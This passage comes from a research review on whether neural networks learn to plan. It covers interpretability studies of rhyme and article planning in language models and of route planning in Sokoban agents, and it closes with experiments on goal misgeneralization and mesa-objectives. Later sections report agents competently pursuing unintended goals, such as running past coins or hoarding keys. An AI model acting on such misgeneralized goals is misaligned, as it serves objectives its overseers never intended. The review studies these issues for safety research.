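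*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) also supports the breadcrumbs explanation. In Google's Gemma 2, features that were directly useful for the next token contributed more to predictions of later tokens than pre-cached features did. How far ahead a model's activations carry information may also depend on the task. According to *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), activations relate mainly to the next few tokens in an artificial grammar, but to more distant tokens in path-finding.

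### "An accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen's main example is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". A good continuation is "an accountant", but the model has to write the article first. If it hasn't identified the profession by then, the best it can do is favour "a", which is much more common.

Five models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion weights, were tested on 458 descriptions of professions and objects. The right article was "an" for 105 of them. All five models produced "a" in over 80 per cent of the cases that called for it, but only the 14B model did as well on "an". The two smallest models always wrote "a", and the 4B and 8B models were in between.

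In a similar task, there were five dogs and four went away, so the sentence should continue "there is 1". The smaller models tended to write "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction, but the result did not influence the verb. The 8B and 14B models used the right verb every time.

To see how the models choose the article, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that re-expresses the work of a layer as a large number of features, most of them inactive at any moment. People can often label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. In the 14B model, the process runs roughly as follows:

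1. The description activates features for "accountant" at the word "is", before the model has written an article.
2. These features activate others that promote "an".
3. The model writes "an" and then "accountant".

The researchers tested this account with two interventions. In cases the models got right, they set the features for the planned word to zero, which made the correct article less likely. In cases the models got wrong, they multiplied the same features by five, which greatly improved performance. Boosting randomly chosen features did not help. Both effects appeared almost entirely in "an" cases, presumably because a model that prefers the more common "a" gets the "a" cases right without these features.

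Boosting also worked in the 4B and 8B models, so these have at least the beginnings of the same mechanism. When they failed on "an", far fewer of the relevant features were active than when they succeeded.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the feature for "accountant" might promote "an" directly, because the two often occur together. They changed the features for the planned word while holding all other features fixed. The effects became much weaker, so most of the influence passes through intermediate features, as in the second step. They also address the objection that the model may treat "an accountant" as one long word, replying that this is much less plausible for "is 1", where the mechanism is similar.

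The mechanism doesn't work everywhere. In Spanish, the models had to choose between "el" and "la" before a noun. The best models produced "la" in at most 60 per cent of the cases that needed it, and switching or boosting the few planning features had little effect. In ten Chinese sentences, the models had to write a measure word, similar to "loaf" in "a loaf of bread", before the noun. Swapping the features for the planned noun between sentences produced the expected new measure word up to 52 per cent of the time, and the effect was generally stronger in larger models.

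These results are compatible with those of Wu and colleagues because the two papers test for different things. The features for "accountant" help the model predict the next token, "an", so short-sighted training could also produce them. Wu and colleagues would count these features as breadcrumbs, while Hanna and Ameisen would count them as backward planning.

A predictor that knew only that "an" is correct in 105 of the 458 cases would have an average loss of 0.78 bits on the article, while one that could foresee every noun would have a loss of zero. Next-token prediction therefore rewards this foresight immediately, whereas the reward for choosing a rhyme early is spread over several less predictable words.

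### The "rabbit" couplet

The best-known evidence of planning over a longer distance comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The words before the rhyme also changed, from "like a starving", which leads up to an animal, to "a powerful", which doesn't. When they injected features for "green", a word that neither rhymes nor fits the context, the model ended the line with "green". The representation of the last word therefore passed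 both the forward and the backward test.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) note in *What's the plan?* that this evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one model, and that outsiders cannot check them because Anthropic has not released the model.

Hanna and Ameisen (Ameisen also worked on the Claude study) looked for the same behaviour in Qwen-3 models, using 985 first lines. The 14B model completed about 60 per cent of them with a perfect rhyme. When it starts the second line, it seems to represent little about how the line will end. Features that detect the approaching end of the line then direct the model's attention back to the end of the first line, where it picks up the sound it has to match. When the researchers activated these features early, the models rhymed early, sometimes several times in a row, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

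For the forward test, they suppressed the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line and added those from another couplet. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, a substantial effect for models that don't rhyme reliably even without the intervention. In the 8B and 14B models, the intervention also changed the words leading up to the rhyme by more than random variation would.

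But the new words did not lead up to the new rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original line and the altered one, and had the model complete each while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme about equally often after either line. If it had written the altered line to lead up to the new rhyme, it should have produced the rhyme more often after that line.

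The researchers did find signs of planning over shorter distances. For example, features for "night" were sometimes active in the 14B model before it completed the phrase "in the night". The researchers also activated such features while a model continued unrelated children's stories, and checked whether it wrote a coherent passage that contained the corresponding word and led up to it. Even the 14B model did so in only about 10 per cent of cases.

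### Why the couplet studies disagree

Other studies of couplets range from finding no planning to finding it almost everywhere. They test different models, intervene in different places, and count different things as planning.

| Study | Models | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Suppress or add a particular word at the line break | Changes the last word and the words leading up to it |
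| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | Swap rhyming sounds at the end of the first line | Changes the rhyme in larger models, but the new line doesn't favour it |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Add the average difference between two groups of rhymes near the end of the first line | Changes the rhyme and the words leading up to it |
| Ma and Rui | Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, up to 70B | Copy activations from a line with another ending | At the line break, changes the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B |

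Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is universal in language models with at least about a billion weights. In one of their examples, Gemma 2 9B continued a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After they steered it towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

However, they often steered at the last word of the first line. Changing the activations there is much like changing the word itself, so any model that can rhyme should then produce a different rhyme, even if it attends back to that word only when it generates the rhyme, as Qwen-3 seems to do.

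Ma and Rui's experiment separates the two possibilities better. They took a line ending in "fright" and replaced the activations at one position with those from the same line ending in "fear". When they did this at the last word, the larger models usually rhymed with "fear". When they did it at the line break, in all layers at once, Gemma-3-27B followed the new rhyme 67 per cent of the time, but no other model exceeded 7 per cent. Probes had also found the rhyme at the line break in the largest Qwen and Llama models, but those models evidently did not use it there.

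In Gemma-3-27B, the influence on the rhyme moves from the last word of the first line to the line break at around the thirtieth of 62 layers. Five attention heads carry most of the information. Size alone can't explain why only this model shows the shift, since Llama-3.1-70B is much larger and does not. The patching experiments used only five pairs of first lines, and they measured the final rhyme, not whether the words before it prepared for it. Gemma-3-27B resembles Claude in where it keeps the rhyme, but Ma and Rui's results do not show that it plans backward from the rhyme.

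Maar and colleagues did test for backward planning, but by a different method from Hanna and Ameisen's. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. All the models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. This test may be more sensitive, because Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place, and a model that can look up the rhyme there has little need for clues in the second line. But the subject of the poem might produce the same result without any planning. A first line that ends in "night" tends to lead to a second line about darkness, and "light" is a likely word in such a line whether or not it has to rhyme.

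### Planning in short programs

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Nainani, Watts and colleagues gave the carrot line to the 2-billion-weight version of Gemma 2, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step, so the researchers concluded that the model was improvising.

To pass their test, a feature must point to a particular later word, and suppressing the feature must change the next token, change at least one token in between and remove the later word. The test is strict, so a model that had selected a sound but not yet a word would fail it.

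The same model did pass the test on some programming tasks. One was to sort a list of pairs by their second entry, which Python numbers 1 because it counts from 0. Just before the model wrote the comma that precedes the sorting rule, features for the later "1" were already active. Suppressing them made the model close the bracket instead, and the program no longer worked.

Of 60 tasks that the model could solve, Nainani and colleagues classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. The rest met neither definition or were unclear. The researchers found no rule that predicted which method the model used, and it sometimes switched methods from one token to the next. Planning therefore can't be a fixed property of a model or its size.

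### Before and after further training

Claude 3.5 Haiku and the Qwen-3 models in the main experiments had all received further training after pretraining, so their planning might come from that later training instead of next-token prediction.

Hanna and Ameisen also tested the base versions of Qwen-3, which had only been pretrained. Those with at least 1.7 billion weights were slightly better at choosing "an" than the further-trained versions. The further-trained versions were better at choosing between "is" and "are", and only they learned to use "is" reliably. The researchers suggest that this is because sentences about accountants resemble ordinary text, whereas further training emphasises arithmetic more. They compared only the models' answers, not the mechanisms behind them.

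Nainani and colleagues also looked inside the base version of Gemma 2. It solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. They had selected tasks that the further-trained model could solve, and the planning tasks may have been harder, so the drop doesn't prove that planning was the difficulty. But the base model often planned, sometimes towards the wrong token. Nainani and colleagues conclude that further training improves the choice of plan rather than creating the ability to plan.

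Next-token prediction alone can therefore produce some planning, at least over short distances. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that models learn to plan only after exhausting simpler ways to lower their loss, partly because teacher forcing supplies the correct article even when the model fails to predict it.

### Is a planned word an objective?

A planned word represents an outcome that steers the output. Injecting "green" changes the line Claude writes, much as moving the stored exit changes the path of a maze agent that subtracts positions. But a system pursuing a goal should also find ways to reach it in unfamiliar situations, and the evidence for that is weaker. When Hanna and Ameisen activated features for words like "accountant" in the middle of unrelated stories, the models often wrote the word but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. The feature seems to make the word more likely everywhere,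 but to influence the preceding words only where the model has learned a specific connection.

There is some evidence that Claude represents alternative line endings. It represented "rabbit" and "habit" at the same time, and suppressing one led it to use the other. Claude may have compared the two words by working out how well a line could end in each. It could also have simply ranked them, as an image classifier scores labels, and used the second word when the first was suppressed. The suppression experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

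A case from the base version of Gemma 2 looks more like a ranking. The model had to compute tetrahedral numbers, whose formula is *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6. It had active features for the "2" it needed and for a minus sign that belonged to a wrong formula, and it wrote the wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, it wrote the correct one. If the model did compare where the two options led, doing so did not prevent the mistake.

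So planned words satisfy the first of the three conditions for a mesa-optimizer, but there is little evidence that the models compare alternatives and select one by an internal score. The targets also change with the passage, because a different description calls for a different profession and the next couplet needs another rhyme. Only the mechanisms in the weights stay the same across texts, and even these seem piecemeal, since Qwen-3 uses separate ones for articles and rhymes.

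These experiments could easily miss a lasting mesa-objective, which would have to influence many different texts in a consistent direction. They trace the causes of a particular word, but a lasting objective might not correspond to any single word. Hanna and Ameisen suggest looking instead for the causes of broader actions, such as refusing a request or making a certain suggestion. Researchers would first have to find a pattern of activations that corresponds to the action.

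## Inside reinforcement learning agents that play Sokoban

Some of the most detailed evidence of learned planning comes from agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. These agents learned from rewards, without labels or search results to imitate. Researchers have traced much of how one of them turns a picture of a puzzle into a plan.

### A puzzle with irreversible moves

A Sokoban level is a grid of floor and wall squares with several boxes and the same number of targets. The player walks up, down, left or right, pushes a box by walking into it, and wins by getting every box onto a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so some mistakes are permanent. A box pushed into a corner can never be moved again, and a box in a narrow passage can cut the player off from the rest of the level. Solving Sokoban levels in general is PSPACE-complete, and no efficient method is known for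 problems in that class.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained agents on up to 900,000 generated levels, each with four boxes and a playable area of 8 by 8 squares. An agent earned 1 for each box it pushed onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. It lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step. A complete solution earns 14, minus the step penalties. An agent that pushes the nearest box onto the nearest target earns 1 immediately, but if that box blocks the way to the other targets, the agent may miss most of the remaining 13.

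Training on Sokoban should favour search, according to the argument from varied tasks, because there are too many levels to memorize and a habit that works in one level can make another unsolvable.

### A network without a planner

Earlier networks for such puzzles often had planning machinery built in. Guez and colleagues wanted to know whether a more ordinary network could learn to plan from reward. Their design, the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), is convolutional and recurrent. The main version has three layers and runs all three before each move three times over, with each run called a tick. The network's memory has the same layout as the board, with a set of numbers for every square, and it carries over from one move to the next.

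After a billion training steps, the networks solved these shares of new levels:

| Network | Built-in planning structure | Levels solved (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| DRC | None | 99 |
| ResNet (a deep convolutional network) | None | 96 |
| Plain convolutional network | None | 92 |
| I2A | Simulates future moves | 84 |
| LSTM (recurrent, without a board-shaped memory) | None | 74 |
| ATreeC | Search tree | 57 |

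Many of these levels were evidently easy, since a plain convolutional network solved 92 per cent of them. For a harder set, Guez and colleagues kept only levels that a trained network had failed ten times. They held the DRC agents still for up to ten steps at the start of each level, which gave the networks more time to process the same picture. The agents solved about 5 per cent more of the harder levels, but the LSTM did not improve.

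The researchers also varied the design and the number of training levels, and the results bear on two of the theoretical arguments. A version with nine separate layers, run once per move, learned more slowly at first than the version that reused three layers, but it eventually solved more of the harder levels (94 per cent against 91.5). Reusing weights within a move therefore seems to speed up learning without being essential, though both versions also reuse their weights from move to move.

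When trained on only 10,000 levels, the standard DRC had a success rate 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels. For a smaller version with one layer and one tick, the gap was 33.5 points. In the regression experiments, by contrast, larger networks had memorized more. Networks trained on 1,000 Sokoban levels did worse even on those levels. Guez and colleagues suspect that a larger training set helps because it contains easier levels that prepare an agent for harder ones.

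"An Investigation of Model-Free Planning" deliberately defines planning by behaviour, counting an agent as a planner if it copes with new situations, learns from little data and benefits from extra computing time. The DRC agent meets this standard, but so could a large set of heuristics that takes several ticks of computation to settle on an answer.

### Reading and changing the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own DRC agent and looked for plans in its memory. For every square, they trained probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer. Each probe used only the numbers stored for that square. These probes did far better than probes given the picture of the level, so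 the network had computed information about its future moves that was not plain from the input.

Together, the answers for all the squares form a map of intended routes. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, or 15 ticks, in 1,000 levels and read the map after each tick. The map matched the agent's later behaviour better and better, although the agent received no new information.

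Routes grew forwards from the boxes in some specially built levels and backwards from the targets in others, and several could grow at once. In one level, the agent first planned to push a box down a short corridor, where the box would have blocked the agent's way. A few ticks later, the map showed a longer route that worked. Bush and colleagues take such revisions as signs that the agent evaluates its plans. The examples show plans improving, but they don't establish what causes the improvement.

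To test whether the plans affect behaviour, the researchers built 400 levels with a short and a long route, 200 for the agent's path and 200 for a box's path. Without interference, the agent took the short route. The researchers then used the directions their probes had learned to alter the agent's memory. They added the signal for "never" to squares on the short route and, at the start of the long route, a signal pointing towards it. The agent had to work out the rest of the long route itself.

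At the third layer, interventions on the agent's own path led it to solve the level by the long route in 98.8 per cent of cases, and interventions on the box's path did so in 80.6 per cent. Changes of similar size in random directions did so in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of cases, respectively. At the first layer, the box interventions succeeded in only 56.2 per cent of cases, compared with 31.5 per cent for random directions.

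In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained another DRC and ran a harder test on ordinary difficult levels. Their probe predicted more than 90 per cent of box pushes 50 steps in advance. When they changed the planned direction of a box at its current square, the agent pushed it in the new direction 49.3 per cent of the time. In 82.5 per cent of cases, the agent followed at least one of the three alternative directions.

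Many of the failed changes would have got the box stuck, so the network may have checked the altered plan and rejected it. Alternatively, the changes may have failed because the researchers altered only one square, and the plan stored for the other squares still contradicted the change.

### Paying for time to think

The FAR.AI agent also often walked in small circles before touching any box. This lowered its reward, because each step in this version carried a penalty of 0.1, ten times the penalty in the original experiment. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that the agent was circling to gain time to finish its plan.

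Several experiments support this. Most of the circles began in the first five steps of a level, and forcing the agent to stand still for six steps at the start removed about 75 per cent of these early circles. Plans grew faster while the agent circled, by 2.03 squares per step instead of 1.37. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of steps standing still, the agent usually made the same moves afterwards as it had before. They also retrained the network with an option to wait, which carried a smaller penalty than moving, and it replaced many of its circles with waiting.

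The extra time seems to prevent greedy mistakes. In levels that the agent solved only with six extra steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early without them. A penalty per step is a form of speed bias, which in theory should favour quick heuristics over planning. Here the penalty was too weak to do so, because six steps reduce the reward by only 0.6, whereas a fatal mistake forfeits the reward of 10 for finishing and leaves the agent accumulating step penalties until time runs out.

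Bush and colleagues also studied when the plans appear during training. They saved a copy of their network after every million training steps for the first 50 million. For each copy, they measured how well probes could read its plans and how many additional levels it solved with five extra steps. The two measures rose together, and the agent began to benefit reliably from extra time only once its plans were readable. This fits the explanation that extra time helps by improving the plans, though many other abilities also develop during training.

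### How the network builds a plan

Probes show what a network stores but not how the network computed it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the FAR.AI network's procedure from its weights. The network has three layers of 32 channels each, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and found that 59 store planned paths. For example, a high number in a "push right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

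Some of these path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover moves further ahead. The network needs both because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions at different times. The long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over.

Suppose a box has a target four squares to its right, with open floor in between. In an idealized version, the network makes its plan like this:

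1. Filters that detect boxes and targets mark the first push and the last push of a possible route. Here they mark "push right" on the box's own square and on the square just left of the target.
2. Other filters copy each mark to the neighbouring square, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. After one round, the two ends meet.
3. Walls and targets put negative numbers into the path channels, which stop the route from running on.

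A separate set of filters lets a route turn a corner. These filters have smaller weights, so the network tends to extend the route straight ahead until something is in the way.

When a route runs into a wall, the same copying filters spread the negative number at the wall back along the route, erasing it square by square. A previously weaker alternative at the last junction can then replace it. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in a level where the route back from the target first leads to a dead end. They changed the negative numbers at the wall to positive ones, and the network planned a route through the wall. In a larger test of 512 levels, the same change kept the neighbouring part of the plan from fading in 85.1 per cent of cases for the long-term channels, but only 48.9 per cent for the short-term ones, where negative numbers also have other uses.

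If two routes are open, a winner-takes-all mechanism selects one. The short-term channels for different directions suppress one another at each square, so a slightly stronger direction soon becomes the only active one. In one level, a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes were active at first, but only one remained active after about two moves. When the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

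Further channels pick out the next move at the agent's own position and pass it to the output.

Another experiment tested how much the network relies on stored plans. The researchers erased what a channel had carried over from the previous step but let the network recompute the channel's value from the current picture. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still caused a drop of 41.3 per cent, so the larger number of path channels does not explain the gap.

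The researchers also used this explanation to improve the network. It had failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15 squares because the marks faded before the route was complete. The researchers made the weights that maintain and extend the marks 20 per cent stronger, and the network then solved such levels up to 25 by 25.

This procedure appeared early in training, with the winner-takes-all connections formed after 19 million steps, less than 1 per cent of the total. Gradient descent may have been able to find it because each part is useful before the others exist. A mark beside a box already indicates a push, and each additional square of extension lets the agent plan a little further ahead. The training levels also ranged from easy to hard, and the agent received a reward for each box it pushed onto a target. The star-graph task had no such intermediate steps.

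### Is the agent a mesa-optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues say that their work establishes that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. They distinguish their agent from networks that learn regression from examples in the input, because those networks do not act in an environment. As evidence, they point to the agent's planning procedure and to what they regard as a learned value function.

The researchers argue that the path channels resemble a Q function, the estimate of each move's value that Q-learning produces. Targets raise the numbers in these channels, obstacles lower them, and the filters carry both effects along a route. The numbers at a box's square therefore depend on where each direction leads, and the winner-takes-all mechanism selects the direction with the highest number. An image classifier's scores for "cat" and "dog" do not depend on the consequences of choosing either label.

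*Pacing Outside the Box*, a 2024 post about the group's project, already called the DRC a mesa-optimizer. But the group's 2024 paper reported, with low confidence, that the network does not search in the strict sense. The researchers had used a probe to look for a value for each plan and had not found one. The extra time the network needed on different levels also did not match the amount of work those levels required from A*, a standard search algorithm. The researchers had also found no sign that the network stored several plans at once.

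In the level with two equally good routes, the network does hold two candidates, and one suppresses the other. Even so, no single number measures how good a whole plan is. The network compares directions square by square, using the strength of a mark as the "score".

That score also differs from the reward. Each step carries a penalty of 0.1, so a good measure of future reward would fall as a route gets longer, but the marks do not include this penalty. The agent usually takes short routes anyway, because routes grow only a few squares per tick and a short one normally connects first. Its stronger marks then suppress the others.

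Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network two half-finished routes for the same box, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares missing. Both led to the target, and the network chose the longer one, although its extra pushes reduce the reward by 0.6. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter one. The researchers had to place the routes in the network's memory to produce the mistake, so it may be rare in ordinary play.

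A mesa-objective may differ from the base objective, so the missing cost does not count against the claim. It is harder to tell whether the network represents "connect a box to a target as soon as possible" as an objective or whether the phrase just describes what its filters do. A procedure that marks open squares outwards from the start of a maze also reaches the exit by a shortest route first, without measuring or preferring any route. The DRC's preference for short routes similarly comes from the order of its computation. Some of its other preferences are accidents of the weights. For example, it favours "down" over "right" in a tie because the "down" channel reinforces itself more strongly.

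The pruning alone would not be search either, since it resembles the dead-end filling that a maze network learned. Unlike that network, the DRC also chooses between open routes.

Of the three properties in the strict definition, the agent clearly has the first, because its planned routes steer its moves. It also compares alternatives, at least when routes for the same box conflict. It selects by an internal score if the strength of a mark counts as one, which seems reasonable. On that reading, this agent is a stronger case than the chess network or the language models that plan rhymes. But its preference is spread over many filters, so calling it an "explicitly represented objective" is generous. Researchers could not read or replace the agent's goal at a single place in the network, whereas they could with the maze agent that stores the position of the exit.

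The explanation of the network is also incomplete. The researchers could not interpret 21 of its channels, and they do not know what makes it leave one box and work on another. Moving the agent by a single square sometimes changes its plan for no apparent reason. The unexplained parts of the network could include a more explicit evaluation of plans, or more heuristics.

### How far the result extends

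The DRC has no built-in planner, but its design suits Sokoban unusually well. Its memory has a place for every square, and its small filters pass information to neighbouring squares, just as a push moves a box to a neighbouring square. The network therefore did not have to learn a map of the board for planning routes. In terms of the 2019 toy model, this reduces the training that search requires. The LSTM, whose memory lacked this layout, solved fewer levels and did not improve with extra time.

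There is less evidence of planning in other designs. Both Bush and colleagues and the 2024 FAR.AI paper report signs of planning in a ResNet that plays Sokoban, so planning may not require a memory that lasts from move to move. Bush and colleagues also found preliminary signs of planning in a DRC that plays Mini PacMan, a maze game with food and ghosts. They say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

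The basic results have been replicated in separately trained DRC networks. Bush and colleagues and the FAR.AI group both confirmed that extra time helps, and both found plans that affect behaviour. The 2025 study found path channels and extension filters in four more networks, most of which also had the winner-takes-all pattern. The same researchers ran this check and labelled the channels automatically, so it shows that training consistently produces this solution but does not independently test their interpretation.

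None of these studies isolates the effect of reward. Guez and colleagues also trained DRC networks to imitate an expert's moves, and again the larger network generalized better to new levels, but they compared only how accurately the networks predicted the expert. Looking for path channels in such imitators would be a good way to test whether the plans come from the reward, or from the puzzle and the network's design.

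Training with rewards on varied tasks does not always leave such clear traces of planning. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural TSP Solvers*, Narad, Boussioux and Wagner (2025) studied a transformer trained with rewards on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Each problem had 100 randomly placed cities, and the network's tours were about 99 per cent optimal. Using a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's activations into features, they found features for cities on the outer edge of the map, for dense clusters and for lines that divide the map into regions. These features seem to support good heuristics rather than represent candidate tours.

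The task may explain part of the difference. A poor choice of city makes the tour longer but never makes it impossible to finish, so an agent loses less by choosing greedily than it would in Sokoban. But Narad and colleagues did not test whether the features cause the network's choices. They also examined only the part of the network that reads the map, and a comparison of routes would be more likely to happen in the part that picks the next city.

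## Behaviour of agents and language models trained with reward

Researchers have examined few reward-trained networks as closely as the Sokoban agents. For most others they have only behavioural evidence, which can still reveal a good deal about a goal. If an agent heads for a coin wherever it is, gets around unfamiliar obstacles and changes course when the coin moves, the goal "reach the coin" predicts its actions better than any list of memorized moves.

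Behaviour alone can't show that the agent searches, since the maze agent that subtracts positions also heads for the exit wherever it is, without searching. Testing the agent in more situations rules out smaller collections of habits, but a large network can store very many.

### Agents that pursue the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents that stay competent in a new situation but pursue an unintended goal. They distinguish this from a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or acts at random.

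In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, the only source of reward. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

An agent trained with reward may need very little machinery. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a trained agent got randomly placed coins in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.5 per cent for a policy that picked at random between three ways of moving right. The small difference could come from avoiding monsters and lava.

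Langosco and colleagues also found evidence against one simple kind of search. Their training method uses an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic valued the end of a level highly whether or not a coin was there. When they made the end wall passable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, yet the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. The actor was therefore not choosing moves by comparing the critic's estimates, though it might have used some other internal score.

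The same researchers propose a formal test for goal-directed behaviour. It estimates whether a path is more likely to come from an agent pursuing some reward or from a "device", an arbitrary rule for choosing actions. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old position came from an agent, compared with 0.07 for a path that broke down when the starting point moved. But the test uses only the path, so a lookup table that produced the same moves would also score 0.9999.

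### Changing the training levels

Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels made CoinRun agents much more likely to pursue it, and more randomization helped further. The levels already varied enough in layout to make the agents competent, but to learn the intended goal, the agents also needed levels where the coin was not at the end. Task diversity can therefore favour general skills without leading agents to learn the right goal.

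In a maze version, the reward during training was a piece of cheese in the top right corner. Afterwards, the agents went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and made the region larger. Going to the corner no longer reliably earned the reward, and the agents improved, but they still relied partly on location until the region was quite large. This resembles the image networks that relied on a simple feature even though it was only 95 per cent accurate.

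Another experiment closely resembles the red-door example in the 2019 paper. An agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, so it had learned to follow colour rather than shape.

An agent can also learn to pursue a means to the intended goal as a goal in itself. In a game with keys and chests, the agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. It sometimes tried to reach the pictures of the keys it was already carrying.

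Langosco and colleagues state that goal misgeneralization can happen without mesa-optimization and that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

### Misgeneralization without rewards or search

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define goal misgeneralization without assuming anything about a network's internals. They count behaviour as consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well, whether or not the model represents the goal. They add that goal misgeneralization can occur without explicit search.

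In one example, an agent collects apples for reward and can pick up shields to protect itself from monsters. An agent trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around. When it played for 200 steps, it often destroyed them all but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the period after the monsters were gone, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

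A second agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that always visited them in a wrong order. The agent followed the bot past obstacles and did far worse than a random policy, even though it could observe its negative rewards.

The third example does not involve reinforcement learning. Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, was given ten examples of evaluating expressions such as *j* + *o* − 6, each with two unknowns whose values had to be requested. Given "6 + 2", it responded "What's 6?" A goal of asking at least one question before answering would explain this response, but continuing a pattern from the examples explains it equally well.

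Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce the effect, so the examples don't show how common it is.

### Inside the cheese-maze agent

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained, a convolutional network with 15 layers and 3.5 million weights. During training, the cheese was always within the 5 by 5 squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent went to it in some mazes and towards the top-right corner in others.

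The researchers examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner fork at some square. Always guessing that the agent would reach the cheese was right 71.4 per cent of the time, and a formula based on three distances was right 82.4 per cent of the time. One of the three was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which helped to predict the choice even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps along the path. Straight-line distance should not affect an agent that compares routes by length. The choice therefore looks more like a habit triggered by nearby cheese than a calculation based on route lengths.

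About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. Replacing their values with those from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere changed the most likely move at the fork in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the figure was 11 per cent. The researchers could often send the agent to a chosen part of the maze by setting just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers to a high value.

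This control worked less well the further the chosen square was from the path to the top right corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than editing all 11 channels, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways.

Mini and colleagues also computed the difference in activations between mazes with and without cheese. Subtracting this difference made the agent less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Strengthening the corresponding signal for the corner made the agent more likely to go there, but weakening it had no effect. If the agent weighed cheese against corner on a single scale, changes in both directions should affect its behaviour, unless the signals were already at their limits.

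The stored cheese position clearly represents an outcome that steers the agent, but there is no comparable evidence that the agent compares routes. Its mazes had no loops, so only one route led to each square, and a method like dead-end filling could have found that route. Mini and colleagues describe the agent as having several goals that depend on context. A set of heuristics, some of which use a stored position, fits these findings better than a search with one objective. But the experiments tested for goals, not for plans like those in the DRC agent, so they do not rule out that the agent searches for a route to whichever goal is active.

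### Supervised and reward training on one model

Researchers can isolate the effect of reward more easily in language models, because they can start from one model and change the training signal. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict supplied solutions. In reward training, the model writes its own solutions, and a program typically scores each one 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

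Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a Meta model that reads text and pictures. After some initial supervised training, they trained one copy further on solutions and another with rewards, using equal computation. One task was to use arithmetic to make 24 from four playing cards. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model followed directions through city streets, using commands such as "north" in training and "left" in the test.

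| Task under the new rule | Starting model (per cent) | After reward training | After supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, problems solved | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
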